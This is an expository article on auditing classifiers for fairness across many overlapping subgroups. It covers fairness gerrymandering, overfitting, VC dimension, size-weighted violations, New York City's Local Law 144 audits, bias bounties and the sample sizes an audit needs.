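# Fairness across many subgroups: choosing them, auditing them and the risk of overfitting

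## Why a few groups are too few and all groups are too many

Subgroup fairness is a part of algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat different groups of people alike. It concerns overlapping groups, such as women, Black people, Black women and Black women over 60, whose number grows as more characteristics are combined. The decisions come from a binary classifier, a rule that takes a description of a person and returns a positive or negative answer. A lender's classifier might approve or refuse a loan, and a court's might mark a defendant as high or low risk. The description usually includes protected attributes, such as race, sex or age, which an auditor uses to form the groups to compare. Each person also has a true label, the answer that would have been correct, which for a borrower depends on whether they repay the loan.

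The population is everyone the classifier may be used on, now or later. A sample is the finite set of people, drawn at random from the population, whose records a developer or auditor holds. A fairness claim is about the population, but the evidence for it comes from the sample, and results in the sample can differ greatly from those in the population when groups are small or numerous.

Statistical parity holds when the rate of positive decisions is the same in every group. If a lender approves 40% of all applicants and 30% of those under 25, the disparity for the under-25s (the gap between their rate and the whole population's) is 10 percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier labels positive. It matters most where a positive label harms the person, as when it marks a harmless defendant as dangerous. Himmelreich, Lum and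 colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a developer who knew every true label could still improve statistical parity by making deliberate mistakes. The false positive rate does not have that flaw, but an auditor needs the true labels to compute it.

The same authors write the usual definition of fairness in a form that covers both rates and many others:

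|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G

Here m is a measure of the classifier's performance, m(G) is its value within group G, m(·) is its value over everybody, and ε is a small tolerance. Much debate about fairness concerns the choice of m, but when groups overlap, the harder question is which sets of people should count as a group G.

### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, built what has become the standard example. Half of a population is Black and half white, half are men and half women, and race and sex are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. A classifier accepts a person if and only if that person is a Black man or a white woman. The acceptance rates are then:

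| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks one protected attribute at a time sees only the margins of this table, which are all 50%. The classifier has perfect marginal fairness, but it rejects every Black woman. More data would not help, because the marginal rates are exactly equal in the population. Neither race nor sex alone predicts the decision, but together they determine it. If true labels are fair coin tosses, independent of race and sex, the table's entries are also the false positive rates.

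Black women here are an intersectional subgroup, meaning one defined by two or more protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues called the failure "fairness gerrymandering". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that the name recalls electoral districts whose boundaries produce apparently fair results while favouring one party. A classifier, however, can produce such a pattern without anyone intending it.

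American courts encountered this pattern long before computer scientists named it. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled on a suit by Black women against the company's "last hired, first fired" layoffs. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) reports in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and that all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoffs. The court considered sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964 (white women, as Crenshaw notes), and it suggested that the plaintiffs take their race claim to another pending lawsuit. It refused to let them combine the two claims, warning that new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical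 principles of permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the appeals court affirmed the judgment in part, on the different ground that federal law protects neutral seniority systems even when they perpetuate past discrimination.

The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view of combined claims in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Women held 16 of the employer's 36 supervisory posts, and the post that Jefferies, a Black woman, wanted had gone to a Black man, so the record looked acceptable when sex and race were considered separately. But men or non-Black women had filled every position she had applied for. The court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women, and that treating those two groups fairly is no defence.

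The classifier in the example rejects white men as completely as it rejects Black women. Crenshaw points out that a white man who had to argue race and sex discrimination separately could prove neither, because white women and Black men both do well. Yet she found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim because it combined the two.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether ordinary machine learning produces such classifiers, using four data sets about violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, students' grades and adults' incomes. They trained classifiers to equalise false positive rates across groups formed from single attributes, then searched for badly treated subgroups formed from weighted combinations of attributes. On three of the four data sets, these classifiers treated subgroups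 much less fairly than classifiers trained for subgroup fairness. Reducing marginal unfairness usually reduced subgroup unfairness too, but by less. The exception was the bar exam data, where training for marginal fairness was almost enough to achieve subgroup fairness as well. The small number of protected attributes in that data set, four, does not seem to explain the exception, because the income data had only three and showed a large gap. All of these measurements were made on the training data, so they show that the problem arises on real records but not how far it carries over to new people.

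### When every subset counts

The natural repair is to check more groups: every pair of attributes, every triple, and in the end every set of people that anyone could pick out. Taken that far, the repair breaks down. Here is a sample of ten people, with a plus for positive and a minus for negative:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 44 | 48 | 53 | 59 | 64 | 70 |
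| True label | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| Classifier's answer | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | + |

The classifier is right about eight of the ten people. Its two errors, C and H, are both false positives, and since five people are truly negative, its false positive rate is 2/5, or 40%. If any subset counts as a subgroup, C and H form one. That subgroup's false positive rate is 100%, 60 points above the rate for all ten people, and its accuracy is 0%, compared with 80% overall.

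C and H have nothing in common except that the classifier got them wrong. Nearly every classifier in use gets some people wrong and others right, so it could be accused of unfairness to a group made up of its own errors. Kearns and colleagues raise this case to show why nobody can insist on fairness to every subgroup. With statistical parity, the problem is even worse than they suggest. The people a classifier rejects form a subgroup with an acceptance rate of zero, so even a classifier that never errs would fail unless it gave everybody the same answer.

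Kearns and colleagues describe the accusation as overfitting a fairness constraint. In machine learning, overfitting means fitting a rule to the accidents of a sample. Suppose the classifier errs on truly negative people at random, with a 40% chance for each, whatever their attributes. In the population, no group defined by attributes then has a higher false positive rate than any other. Most samples will still contain some false positives, and the group made up of only those people will always have a rate of 100%. An auditor can even describe that group with a rule, such as "aged exactly 31 or 59". But new truly negative people who fit the rule will have the same 40% risk as everyone else, so the 60-point disparity in the sample does not exist in the population.

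A developer who retrained the classifier to help people aged 31 or 59 would be correcting for noise and would probably make it less accurate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training classifiers when subgroups are small, calls this mistake fairness overfitting. The term also fits the opposite error, in which a classifier satisfies a fairness condition on the training sample but the disparity persists in the population.

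The problem with the charge about C and H is that a similar charge would have fitted whatever the classifier did. The family of all subsets includes all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of the ten people, counting the empty one. If the errors had fallen on B and I instead, the subset containing just those two would have matched equally well. In learning theory, a family of rules shatters a set of people if, for each subset of that set, some rule in the family picks out everyone in the subset and no one else in the set. The VC dimension of the family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The family of all subsets shatters these ten people and would shatter any number of people, so its VC dimension is infinite.

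By comparison, the family of age cut-offs contains the rules "under a" and "a or older" for every age a. Given B and H, these rules can pick out neither person, either one or both, so the family shatters a set of two. It cannot shatter three people of different ages, because no single cut-off separates the middle one from the other two. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, even though it contains a different pair of rules for every possible age. It can produce 20 of the 1,024 subsets of the ten people, and the subset containing only C and H is not one of them. For 1,000 people of different ages, it could produce 2,000 subsets, while the total number of subsets has 302 digits. In general, by Sauer's lemma, a family of VC dimension d can pick out at most on the order of nᵈ different subsets of n people.

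Race and sex, coded as two yes/no attributes as in the earlier example, are harmless by this standard. They divide people into four kinds, and the family of all possible rules about those kinds has only 16 members and a VC dimension of 4. An audit can therefore catch the mistreatment of Black women without using the family of all subsets.

### A family fixed in advance

Kearns and colleagues propose a middle course, which is to choose a family G of subgroups before seeing the data and require fairness across every subgroup in it. Each subgroup is a yes/no rule g applied to a person's protected attributes x, with g(x) = 1 for members and g(x) = 0 for everyone else. The family can be exponentially large or infinite, as long as its rules share enough structure to keep its VC dimension finite. One natural choice is the set of all intersections of protected attributes. *Intersectional Fairness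 via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of white women older than 60.

Only the family of subgroups has to be chosen in advance. An auditor can search within it after seeing the classifier's decisions, and may well find a subgroup that nobody had in mind. If the sample is large enough for the family's VC dimension, the violations in the sample, weighted by subgroup size, are close to those in the population for all the subgroups at once, so a large violation found this way is probably real.

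This answers part of the Missouri court's worry about permutation and combination. The number of classes is less of a statistical obstacle than it looks, because the difficulty depends on how many different ways the family's groups can divide a sample. The rest of the worry remains, because somebody has to decide which attributes and combinations belong in G, and people who form a group only under a rule outside the family get no protection as that group.

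The proposal falls between two older ideas of fairness. Group fairness, as usually practised, compares a few large groups. An auditor can check it without assuming anything about the population, but it constrains only averages, so it guarantees almost nothing to any particular person. Individual fairness offers guarantees to each person, for instance that similar people receive similar treatment, or that a less qualified applicant never gets preference over a more qualified one. But someone must first decide who counts as similar, or how attributes relate to qualification, and the data alone cannot settle either question.

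Shrinking the subgroups moves a definition from group fairness towards individual fairness. Kearns and colleagues note that, for yes/no decisions, the promise about qualifications can be read as a demand for equal false positive rates across subgroups of one person each, and that its proponents had to assume a particular form for the true labels to achieve it. Without such an assumption, a group of one is useless as evidence because the classifier's accuracy on it is always either 0 or 1, as Himmelreich and colleagues remark. A structured family of subgroups stops well short of groups of one. A white woman of 65 gets a guarantee about white women, people over 60, white women over 60 and every other subgroup in G to which she belongs, but she gets no guarantee about herself alone.

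### Weighting disparities by size

A structured family can still contain tiny subgroups, and in a tiny subgroup even a wide gap proves little. Crenshaw describes a lawsuit that failed for this reason, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983). The court would not let Moore represent all women or all Black employees, so she could rely only on statistics about Black women. Promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, so the court declined to infer discrimination.

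Kearns and colleagues handle small subgroups by multiplying each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population. Write D for the classifier and D = 1 for a positive decision. For statistical parity, the two factors are

α(g) = Pr[g(x) = 1]

β(g) = |Pr[D = 1] − Pr[D = 1 | g(x) = 1]|

and their product α(g) × β(g) is the subgroup's weighted violation. The classifier is fair at level γ if the weighted violation is at most γ for every g in G. For false positive rates, β(g) compares the rates among truly negative people, and the weight becomes Pr[g(x) = 1, y = 0], where y is the true label. That weight is the share of the whole population that is both in the subgroup and truly negative.

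On the crime data, the worst subgroup that Kearns and colleagues found for a classifier trained without any fairness constraint had a weighted violation of 0.026. They describe this as a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a tenth of the population (0.10 × 0.26 = 0.026). For example, suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are truly negative members of the subgroup, and that the false positive rate is 14% overall and 40% in the subgroup. The classifier wrongly labels 40 of the 100 positive, 26 more than it would at the overall rate, and those 26 extra errors are 2.6% of the 1,000. The tenth has to consist of truly negative members. If the subgroup made up a tenth of everyone but only half of its members were truly negative, the weight would be 0.05 and the same gap would give a violation of 0.013.

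A single number of this kind can be the same for situations that feel quite different. A gap of 5.2 points for half the population also gives 0.026, and so does a gap of 52 points for a twentieth of it. For statistical parity, a subgroup and its complement always have the same weighted violation. In the race-and-sex example, Black women are a quarter of the population and have a 50-point gap, which gives 0.125. Everybody else is three quarters of the population and has an acceptance rate of two thirds, a gap of 16.7 points, which also gives 0.125. The weighted violation for women as a whole is zero.

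Weighting violations by group size does not prevent spurious findings of unfairness when every subset counts as a group. C and H, the two people whom the classifier got wrong, make up a fifth of the sample and have a 60-point gap, so their weighted violation is 0.12, nearly as large as the one for the exclusion of every Black woman. Restricting which groups are considered removes the spurious finding. Among groups defined by age cut-offs, the largest weighted violation in the same ten people is 0.04.

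No gap can exceed 100 points, so a subgroup whose weight is below γ passes however the classifier treats it. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this sets a lower standard for the small groups that most need protection.

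## Choosing which subgroups to protect

Weighting disparities by size determines how much a small subgroup counts, but not which subgroups belong in the family G. The choice of subgroups also affects how much data an audit needs and how hard it is to find the worst-treated subgroup.

### Counting subgroups

Suppose that a data set records ten protected attributes with two values each, such as under 60 and 60 or older. An auditor could form these groups:

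| Kind of group | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | Women | 20 |
| Two attributes | Black women | 180 |
| All ten attributes (a full combination) | Black women over 60 with a disability, and so on through all ten | 1,024 |
| Any conjunction, of one to ten attributes | Any of the above | 59,048 |
| Any union of full combinations | Black women and white men, taken as one group | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

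A conjunction joins conditions with "and" and leaves every other attribute open, so "women over 60" includes women of every race. Ten two-valued attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair can be filled in four ways, which gives 180 groups. In a conjunction of any length, each attribute can take its first value, take its second value or be left open. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, including one that has no conditions and covers everybody. A union can include or leave out each of the 1,024 full combinations, so the number of unions, counting the empty one, is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits.

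Groups get smaller as more conditions are used to define them. Each person belongs to exactly one combination that specifies every attribute, so if there are about 1,000 such combinations, a sample of 10,000 people has about ten people in each on average.

Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 full combinations for a plausible European audit with three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12). They suggest that even this may be too low, because Europe has more ethnic groups and nationalities and the list leaves out age. Adding five age bands would raise the number to 12,960. But two attributes are enough to describe the victims of discrimination they mention, such as Hungarian Roma in the housing market, and these lists give only 108 pairs of nationality and ethnic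 background.

A partition, unlike a single subgroup, assigns everyone in the population to exactly one group. The four combinations of race and sex allow 15 partitions. One keeps everybody together, seven make two groups, six make three and one makes four. Eight combinations allow 4,140 partitions. An auditor who reports on a single partition has to decide whether to put Black women with Black men, with white women or on their own. In the earlier example, where the classifier accepts only Black men and white women, 12 of the 15 partitions reveal a disparity. The three that do not are the undivided population, the division by race and the division by sex. A subgroup family avoids the need to choose one partition because its groups can overlap.

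### What different families cover

The table compares six families, again for ten yes/no attributes. The VC dimension measures how rich each family is. Shattering n people takes 2ⁿ different rules, so counting the rules in a family gives the figures marked "at most".

| Family | Example of a group | VC dimension | Who can slip through | Explaining a group to its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | Women | 4 | People mistreated only for a combination | Easy |
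| Conjunctions of up to two attributes | Black women | At most 7 | People mistreated only for three or more attributes together | Easy |
| All conjunctions | Black women over 60 with a disability | 10 | People who have several disadvantages, but not all the same ones | Easy, though long rules can seem arbitrary |
| Linear threshold rules | People with at least two of three disadvantages | 11 | Black women and white men, taken as one group | Hard unless the weights are simple |
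| Decision trees of two questions | Black women and white men, taken as one group | At most 13 | Groups that depend on many attributes at once | Fairly easy |
| Computations of up to ten steps | People with an odd number of ten attributes | At most 126 | Groups that take a longer computation to identify | Often impossible |

Limiting the number of attributes in a conjunction, called its depth, keeps the list manageable. Ten binary attributes give 200 conjunctions of depth one or two, and 1,160 if triples are included. A disparity at a greater depth usually still shows up in the broader groups, but it looks smaller. Suppose the acceptance rate of Black women over 60 is 40 points too low, they make up a quarter of Black women, and the rest are accepted at the normal rate. An audit of pairs will then find a 10-point gap for Black women as a whole.

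Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's hate-speech policy as a large-scale use of conjunctions. According to a 2017 ProPublica investigation, the policy protected any group defined by a conjunction of protected attributes, so it covered Black women separately from Black people and women.

Even the full list of 59,048 conjunctions can miss a large violation when violations are weighted by group size. To extend the race-and-sex example, suppose ten independent yes/no attributes each split the population in half, and a classifier accepts only people with an even number of yeses. Any conjunction that leaves an attribute open has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%, the same as the overall rate. Each full combination has a rate of 0% or 100%, but its share of the population is so small that its weighted violation is only 0.0005. The classifier therefore passes at γ = 0.01, even though the half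 of the population it always rejects has a weighted violation of 0.25 as a group. Without the weighting, this problem would not arise, because a union's acceptance rate is an average of the rates of its parts. If every full combination were within 5 points of the overall rate, every union of them would be too.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting every single-attribute group and the full combinations of attributes that have enough people in the sample. The smaller combinations are dropped. A developer can also add pairs, triples or any other union of interest. Single-attribute groups are included because protecting only the remaining combinations would not guarantee fairness for women as a whole, for example, since many women may belong to the dropped ones. Kim and colleagues think society would not accept a model that was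 unfair on a single attribute, however well it treated the larger combinations.

A linear threshold rule gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weights of a person's attributes and includes in the subgroup everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. With one point each for being Black, female and over 60, a cut-off of three picks out Black women over 60. A cut-off of two picks out everyone with at least two of the three attributes, which no conjunction can do. These rules are therefore good at finding cumulative disadvantage. They also detect the unfairness of the classifier that accepts people with an even number of yeses. People with five or more yeses make up 62% of the population and have an acceptance rate of 40%, which gives a weighted violation of 0.06.

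Kearns and colleagues defined subgroups using linear threshold rules on the 18 protected attributes in their crime data, which gives a VC dimension of 19. With only race and sex, these rules can define 14 of the 16 possible groups. The two missing groups are the people whom the classifier in the race-and-sex example accepts and those whom it rejects. But an audit would still catch the exclusion of Black women, because one of the rules picks out just them. If age is a number, a rule based on age alone cannot pick out people in their forties, because that takes two cut-offs.

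The weights make the result hard to explain. A search might return a rule with a weight of 0.31 on one attribute and −0.12 on another, and few people would recognise themselves as members of such a group. There are also few guarantees for auditing these groups. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) gives an efficient audit for linear threshold rules when the attributes follow a bell curve, but only for rules whose boundary passes through the average person. Each of those groups contains half the population, so the audit doesn't cover minorities.

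A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes/no questions, where each question can depend on the previous answer. Two questions are enough to define a group made up of Black women and white men. Members can see which answers placed them in the group, but two members who gave different answers may have nothing in common. Trees handle counting poorly, since checking whether someone has at least five of ten attributes can take all ten questions.

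The broadest proposal is to protect any group that a simple computation can identify. Kearns and colleagues describe a version of it in work on multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every subgroup of a family. In this version, circuits define the groups by combining yes/no values step by step through operations such as "and" and "or". Nine steps, each checking whether two values differ, are enough to determine whether someone has an odd number of ten attributes. Circuits of up to ten steps can therefore identify the exact group that the even-number classifier rejects, and their VC dimension is far below the 1,024 of all possible unions.

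A collection of groups can have a low VC dimension even when many of the groups are too small to audit. The 1,024 full combinations on their own have a VC dimension of 1, because nobody belongs to two of them, but most contain too few people for an auditor to learn anything about them.

Subgroups defined by conjunctions of two or three attributes seem the best choice for a standard that a company must defend in public, because people can tell whether they belong to one and what a claim about it means. Richer families of subgroups suit a developer's internal search for faults, since a group that nobody can name may still point to one worth fixing.

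### Grounds for choosing

The mathematics does not determine which attributes matter. The law is one place to start, but it can be narrow. In *DeGraffenreid*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to let Black women combine their race and sex discrimination claims, which in effect limited G to single attributes. It thought a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" beyond what the drafters of the statutes had intended. The Fifth Circuit later accepted such a claim, so an employer that wants to limit its legal risk has good reason to check combinations of attributes.

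The figures in the appeal of *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* also show how weighting by size can hide a large disparity affecting a small group. In late 1973 the plant employed 155 Black women, about 1.8% of its workforce. In January 1974 layoffs reduced the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, a cut of about 25%, and all but one of the Black women lost their jobs. The gap between their layoff rate and the overall rate was about 74 points, but multiplying it by their share of the workforce gives a weighted violation of only 0.013, so the layoffs would have passed an audit at γ = 0.02.

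A history of disadvantage is a reason to protect a group even when it is small. Himmelreich and colleagues object to weighting disparities by group size because it violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have historically faced discrimination. With the weighting, a group a tenth as large as another can have ten times the disparity and still pass. They add that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group that is small in the data can be large in the population.

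The weighting can also discourage developers from collecting more data. Suppose a classifier is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted violation is 0.007. If the developer collects more records, so that the group makes up 20%, and both accuracy figures stay the same, the violation rises to 0.14 and the same classifier may now fail the fairness test.

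Which history of discrimination matters depends on the decision. Himmelreich and colleagues cite discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing, Maghrebi French people in the labour market and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. The list of subgroups for a tool that screens tenants should therefore differ from the list for a tool that informs bail decisions. Higher stakes also justify collecting enough data to check more combinations, because a wrongly detained defendant loses far more than someone who sees an irrelevant advertisement.

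An auditor can only check attributes that someone has recorded. Kearns and colleagues' auditor needs each person's protected attributes, true label and decision, but not the other information that the classifier uses. A lender could therefore submit to an audit without revealing its proprietary data. But if nobody has recorded disability, the auditor can't measure how the classifier treats disabled people, whichever family of subgroups they choose, unless another recorded attribute correlates with disability.

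### New York City's list

New York City has put a short list of subgroups into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires the auditor to report on two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity and the 14 combinations of the two, for a total of 23 groups in three partitions.

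The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group in the same partition. Local Law 144 therefore measures disparity as a ratio to the best-treated group rather than as a difference from the whole population. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. However, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no pass mark.

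The final rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate. In the rule's own example, with 2,571 applicants, the lowest ratio is 0.979 in the table by sex and 0.84 in the table by race. Among the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below four fifths, with a ratio of 0.789. They make up only 17 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could omit the only ratio that looks like a problem.

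There is a good argument for omitting it. The tool in the example selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90, the fourth highest of the 14. But reliability depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not on their percentage of the total. Under the rule, a group of four is too large to omit from the second example's 168 applicants, yet an auditor could omit a group of 19,000 from a data set of a million. The Black women at General Motors, who were 1.8% of the workforce, would also have fallen below the threshold.

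Gaps in the data can matter more than the threshold. In the first example, Black women have an impact ratio of 0.876, with 75 of 164 selected, but this leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 16 of those 250 were Black women whom the tool had rejected, and the selection rate for white men, the highest of any group, stayed the same, the ratio would fall below four fifths. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits published under the law and found that missing demographic data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. They also cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which a fifth of 386 impact ratios had missing information, mainly for marginalised Indigenous groups.

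The law leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, so an audit under it can find a problem affecting Black women but not one specific to Black women over 60. Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, attribute the omissions partly to industry lobbying.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the rule as effective from July 5, 2023. It remained in force in 2026, but enforcement had been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a new data analysis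 division. By then, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their automated employment tools.

### Fixed lists and later proposals

When the list of groups is fixed in advance, companies know what they will have to show, and results can be compared across employers. A fixed list also limits manipulation. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that make a tool look fair. Auditors who could choose the groups after seeing the results would have another way to do this, and critics with the same freedom could make a tool look unfair by assembling a group from the classifier's mistakes. Kearns and colleagues make the related objection that Zhang and Neill (2016) ran a serious risk of overfitting by trying to audit all possible subgroups without defining them first.

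Whoever writes the list of protected groups will overlook some, and the people a classifier treats badly may notice the problem long before its developer does. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) describe a way to let outsiders propose groups later without accepting every claim. The idea is modeled on the rewards software companies offer for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a rule g that defines a group, together with a model h that they claim makes fewer errors on that group than the current model does.

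The organiser tests the proposal on held-out data, which the participants have not seen, by multiplying the group's share of the population by the reduction in its error rate. The organiser accepts the proposal if the product is large enough. For example, if h cuts the error rate from 30% to 20% in a group that makes up 5% of the population, the product is 0.005. The organiser then uses h for members of the group and keeps the old model for everyone else, which lowers the overall error rate by 0.005, or half a percentage point. If the overall error rate started at 20%, there could be at most 40 improvements of this size.

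Since groups overlap, an update that helps one group might harm another that had already improved. The algorithm therefore checks the earlier groups after each update. If one of them now does worse than it did under an earlier version of the model, the algorithm restores that version for the group's members.

The held-out data protects against groups that only capture chance patterns in a sample. In the sample of ten people from the previous section, someone could propose the group "aged exactly 31 or 59" and a model that labels everyone in it negative. This would remove the two mistakes from that sample, but the improvement would not carry over to new people, so the proposal would fail on the held-out data. Repeated submissions weaken this protection because each verdict reveals a little about the held-out data. Participants therefore learn little beyond whether their proposal succeeded,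 and the framework needs more held-out data to allow more submissions.

A bounty of this kind tests whether someone can predict better for a group, not whether the group is treated worse than others. In the race-and-sex example, suppose again that the true labels are coin tosses. The classifier rejects every Black woman, but no other model could be right about Black women more than half the time, so nobody could win the bounty by improving predictions for them. Multiplying by the group's share also puts small groups at a disadvantage, as it does in an audit.

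An organiser who cared about disparities could ask only for the rule that defines a group, then measure the group's disparity on fresh data. New York's annual audits would make this fairly simple. The city could keep its 23 groups and invite proposals for others once the results were public. Auditors could then check the proposed groups on the following year's applicants, if employers had recorded the attributes needed to identify the groups' members.

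## How much data an audit of many subgroups needs

A single decision can noticeably change the result for a group as small as the 17 women in New York's worked example. An auditor can calculate in advance how many people are needed to avoid such swings, whether the audit covers one subgroup or thousands.

### From one rate to thousands

Suppose an auditor examines n randomly chosen members of a subgroup. The classifier accepts a share p̂ of them, while its true acceptance rate for the subgroup is p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of an error of ε or more:

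Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose there are M subgroups and the auditor examines at least n members of each. The chance that at least one of the M estimates is off by ε or more cannot exceed the sum of the M separate chances. Statisticians call this rule the union bound. Here the sum is at most 2M × e^(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ, the risk of error that the auditor will accept, and solving for n gives

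n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the auditor wants at least a 95% chance of estimating every rate to within 5 percentage points. This takes about 738 people for a single subgroup. If the auditor checks all 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes/no attributes, each one needs about 2,935. That is only four times as many people per subgroup for almost 60,000 times as many subgroups, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of M. Every tenfold increase in M adds about 460 people per subgroup. Greater precision increases the requirement much faster, and cutting the error from 5 points to 1 multiplies it by 25.

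The union bound holds however much the subgroups overlap. Himmelreich and colleagues offer the corresponding correction for significance tests only where membership in the groups is independent, but the correction doesn't require independence. Overlap makes it more cautious than necessary, because the estimates for similar groups tend to be wrong at the same time. Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious. For one subgroup with a rate near 50%, the usual normal approximation requires 385 people instead of 738, and for 59,048 subgroups it requires about 2,400 in each instead of 2,935.

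For false positive rates, n includes only the subgroup members who are truly negative. If a lender's model predicts repayment and a fifth of borrowers default, only the defaulters count, so the auditor needs data on five times n borrowers.

### Why rare subgroups cost so much

Most auditors have one random sample of the whole population, and a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population supplies about 1% of the sample. To include n people from the smallest subgroup, the sample needs about n/s people, where s is that subgroup's share of the population. The table assumes ten independent yes/no attributes that each split the population in half, and keeps ε and δ at 0.05.

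| Conjunctions audited | Subgroups | People needed in each | Smallest share | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 20 | 1,337 | 1/2 | 2,700 |
| Up to two | 200 | 1,798 | 1/4 | 7,200 |
| Up to three | 1,160 | 2,150 | 1/8 | 17,200 |
| Up to ten | 59,048 | 2,935 | 1/1,024 | 3.0 million |

Going from pairs of attributes to all ten raises the number of people needed in each subgroup by 63% but makes the smallest subgroup 256 times rarer, so almost all of the increase in the total sample comes from rarity. A sample of 3 million people is slightly too small, because about half of the 1,024 full combinations would by chance have fewer than the required 2,935 members. Around 3.2 million people would give a 95% chance that every combination had enough.

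An auditor with a fixed sample can use the same formula to calculate how large the error might be. A sample of 10,000 has about ten people in each full combination, and if the auditor checks all 59,048 conjunctions, the error bound for a group of ten is 86 points. The resolution limit is the group size below which sampling noise hides any disparity of interest. In this audit, the limit is 734 people per group if the error must be at most 10 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets a similar limit for significance tests by calculating how extreme a group's rate must be at each group size for a test to detect it.

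deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a paper on AI regulation, calculates the price of a different guarantee, that a system fails less than 5% of the time for a particular subgroup. An auditor needs 312 members of the subgroup to have an 80% chance of certifying it when its true failure rate is an acceptable 2%. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of users, that means auditing 31,200 people. Even if no member's case goes wrong, certification takes at least 72 of them, so an audit of 400 people cannot certify a subgroup that supplies only 40.

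A larger audit of the whole population does not solve this. In deVadoss's calculations, an audit of 400 people has an 85% chance of approving a system that fails 15% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of users, and 2% of everyone else. With 1,600 people, approval is almost certain. The overall failure rate is below 5%, and more data makes the auditor surer of that without providing useful information about the subgroup.

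Recruiting from each subgroup separately can take far fewer people than random sampling. At the same ε and δ, an audit of New York's 14 combinations of sex and race needs about 1,266 people from each, or 17,700 in total. Native American or Alaska Native women were 17 of the 2,571 applicants in the city's example, so a random sample would need about 190,000 applicants to include 1,266 of them. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures the data needed to audit statistical parity by the minimum number of people from each group.

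But an auditor of a hiring tool can only examine people who applied, unless the employer lets the auditor run the tool on others. Recruiting for each subgroup separately also doesn't reduce the total number of people needed when 1,024 equally common combinations must each supply 2,935 people, because nobody belongs to two of them. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can reduce the number of queries, but *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum that rises with the complexity of the comparisons between groups that the auditor has to learn.

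### Averages over the whole sample

The weighted violation needs far less data, because an auditor can calculate it without estimating any rate within a subgroup. For statistical parity, multiplying out the definition gives

α(g) × β(g) = |Pr[g(x) = 1] × Pr[D = 1] − Pr[g(x) = 1 and D = 1]|

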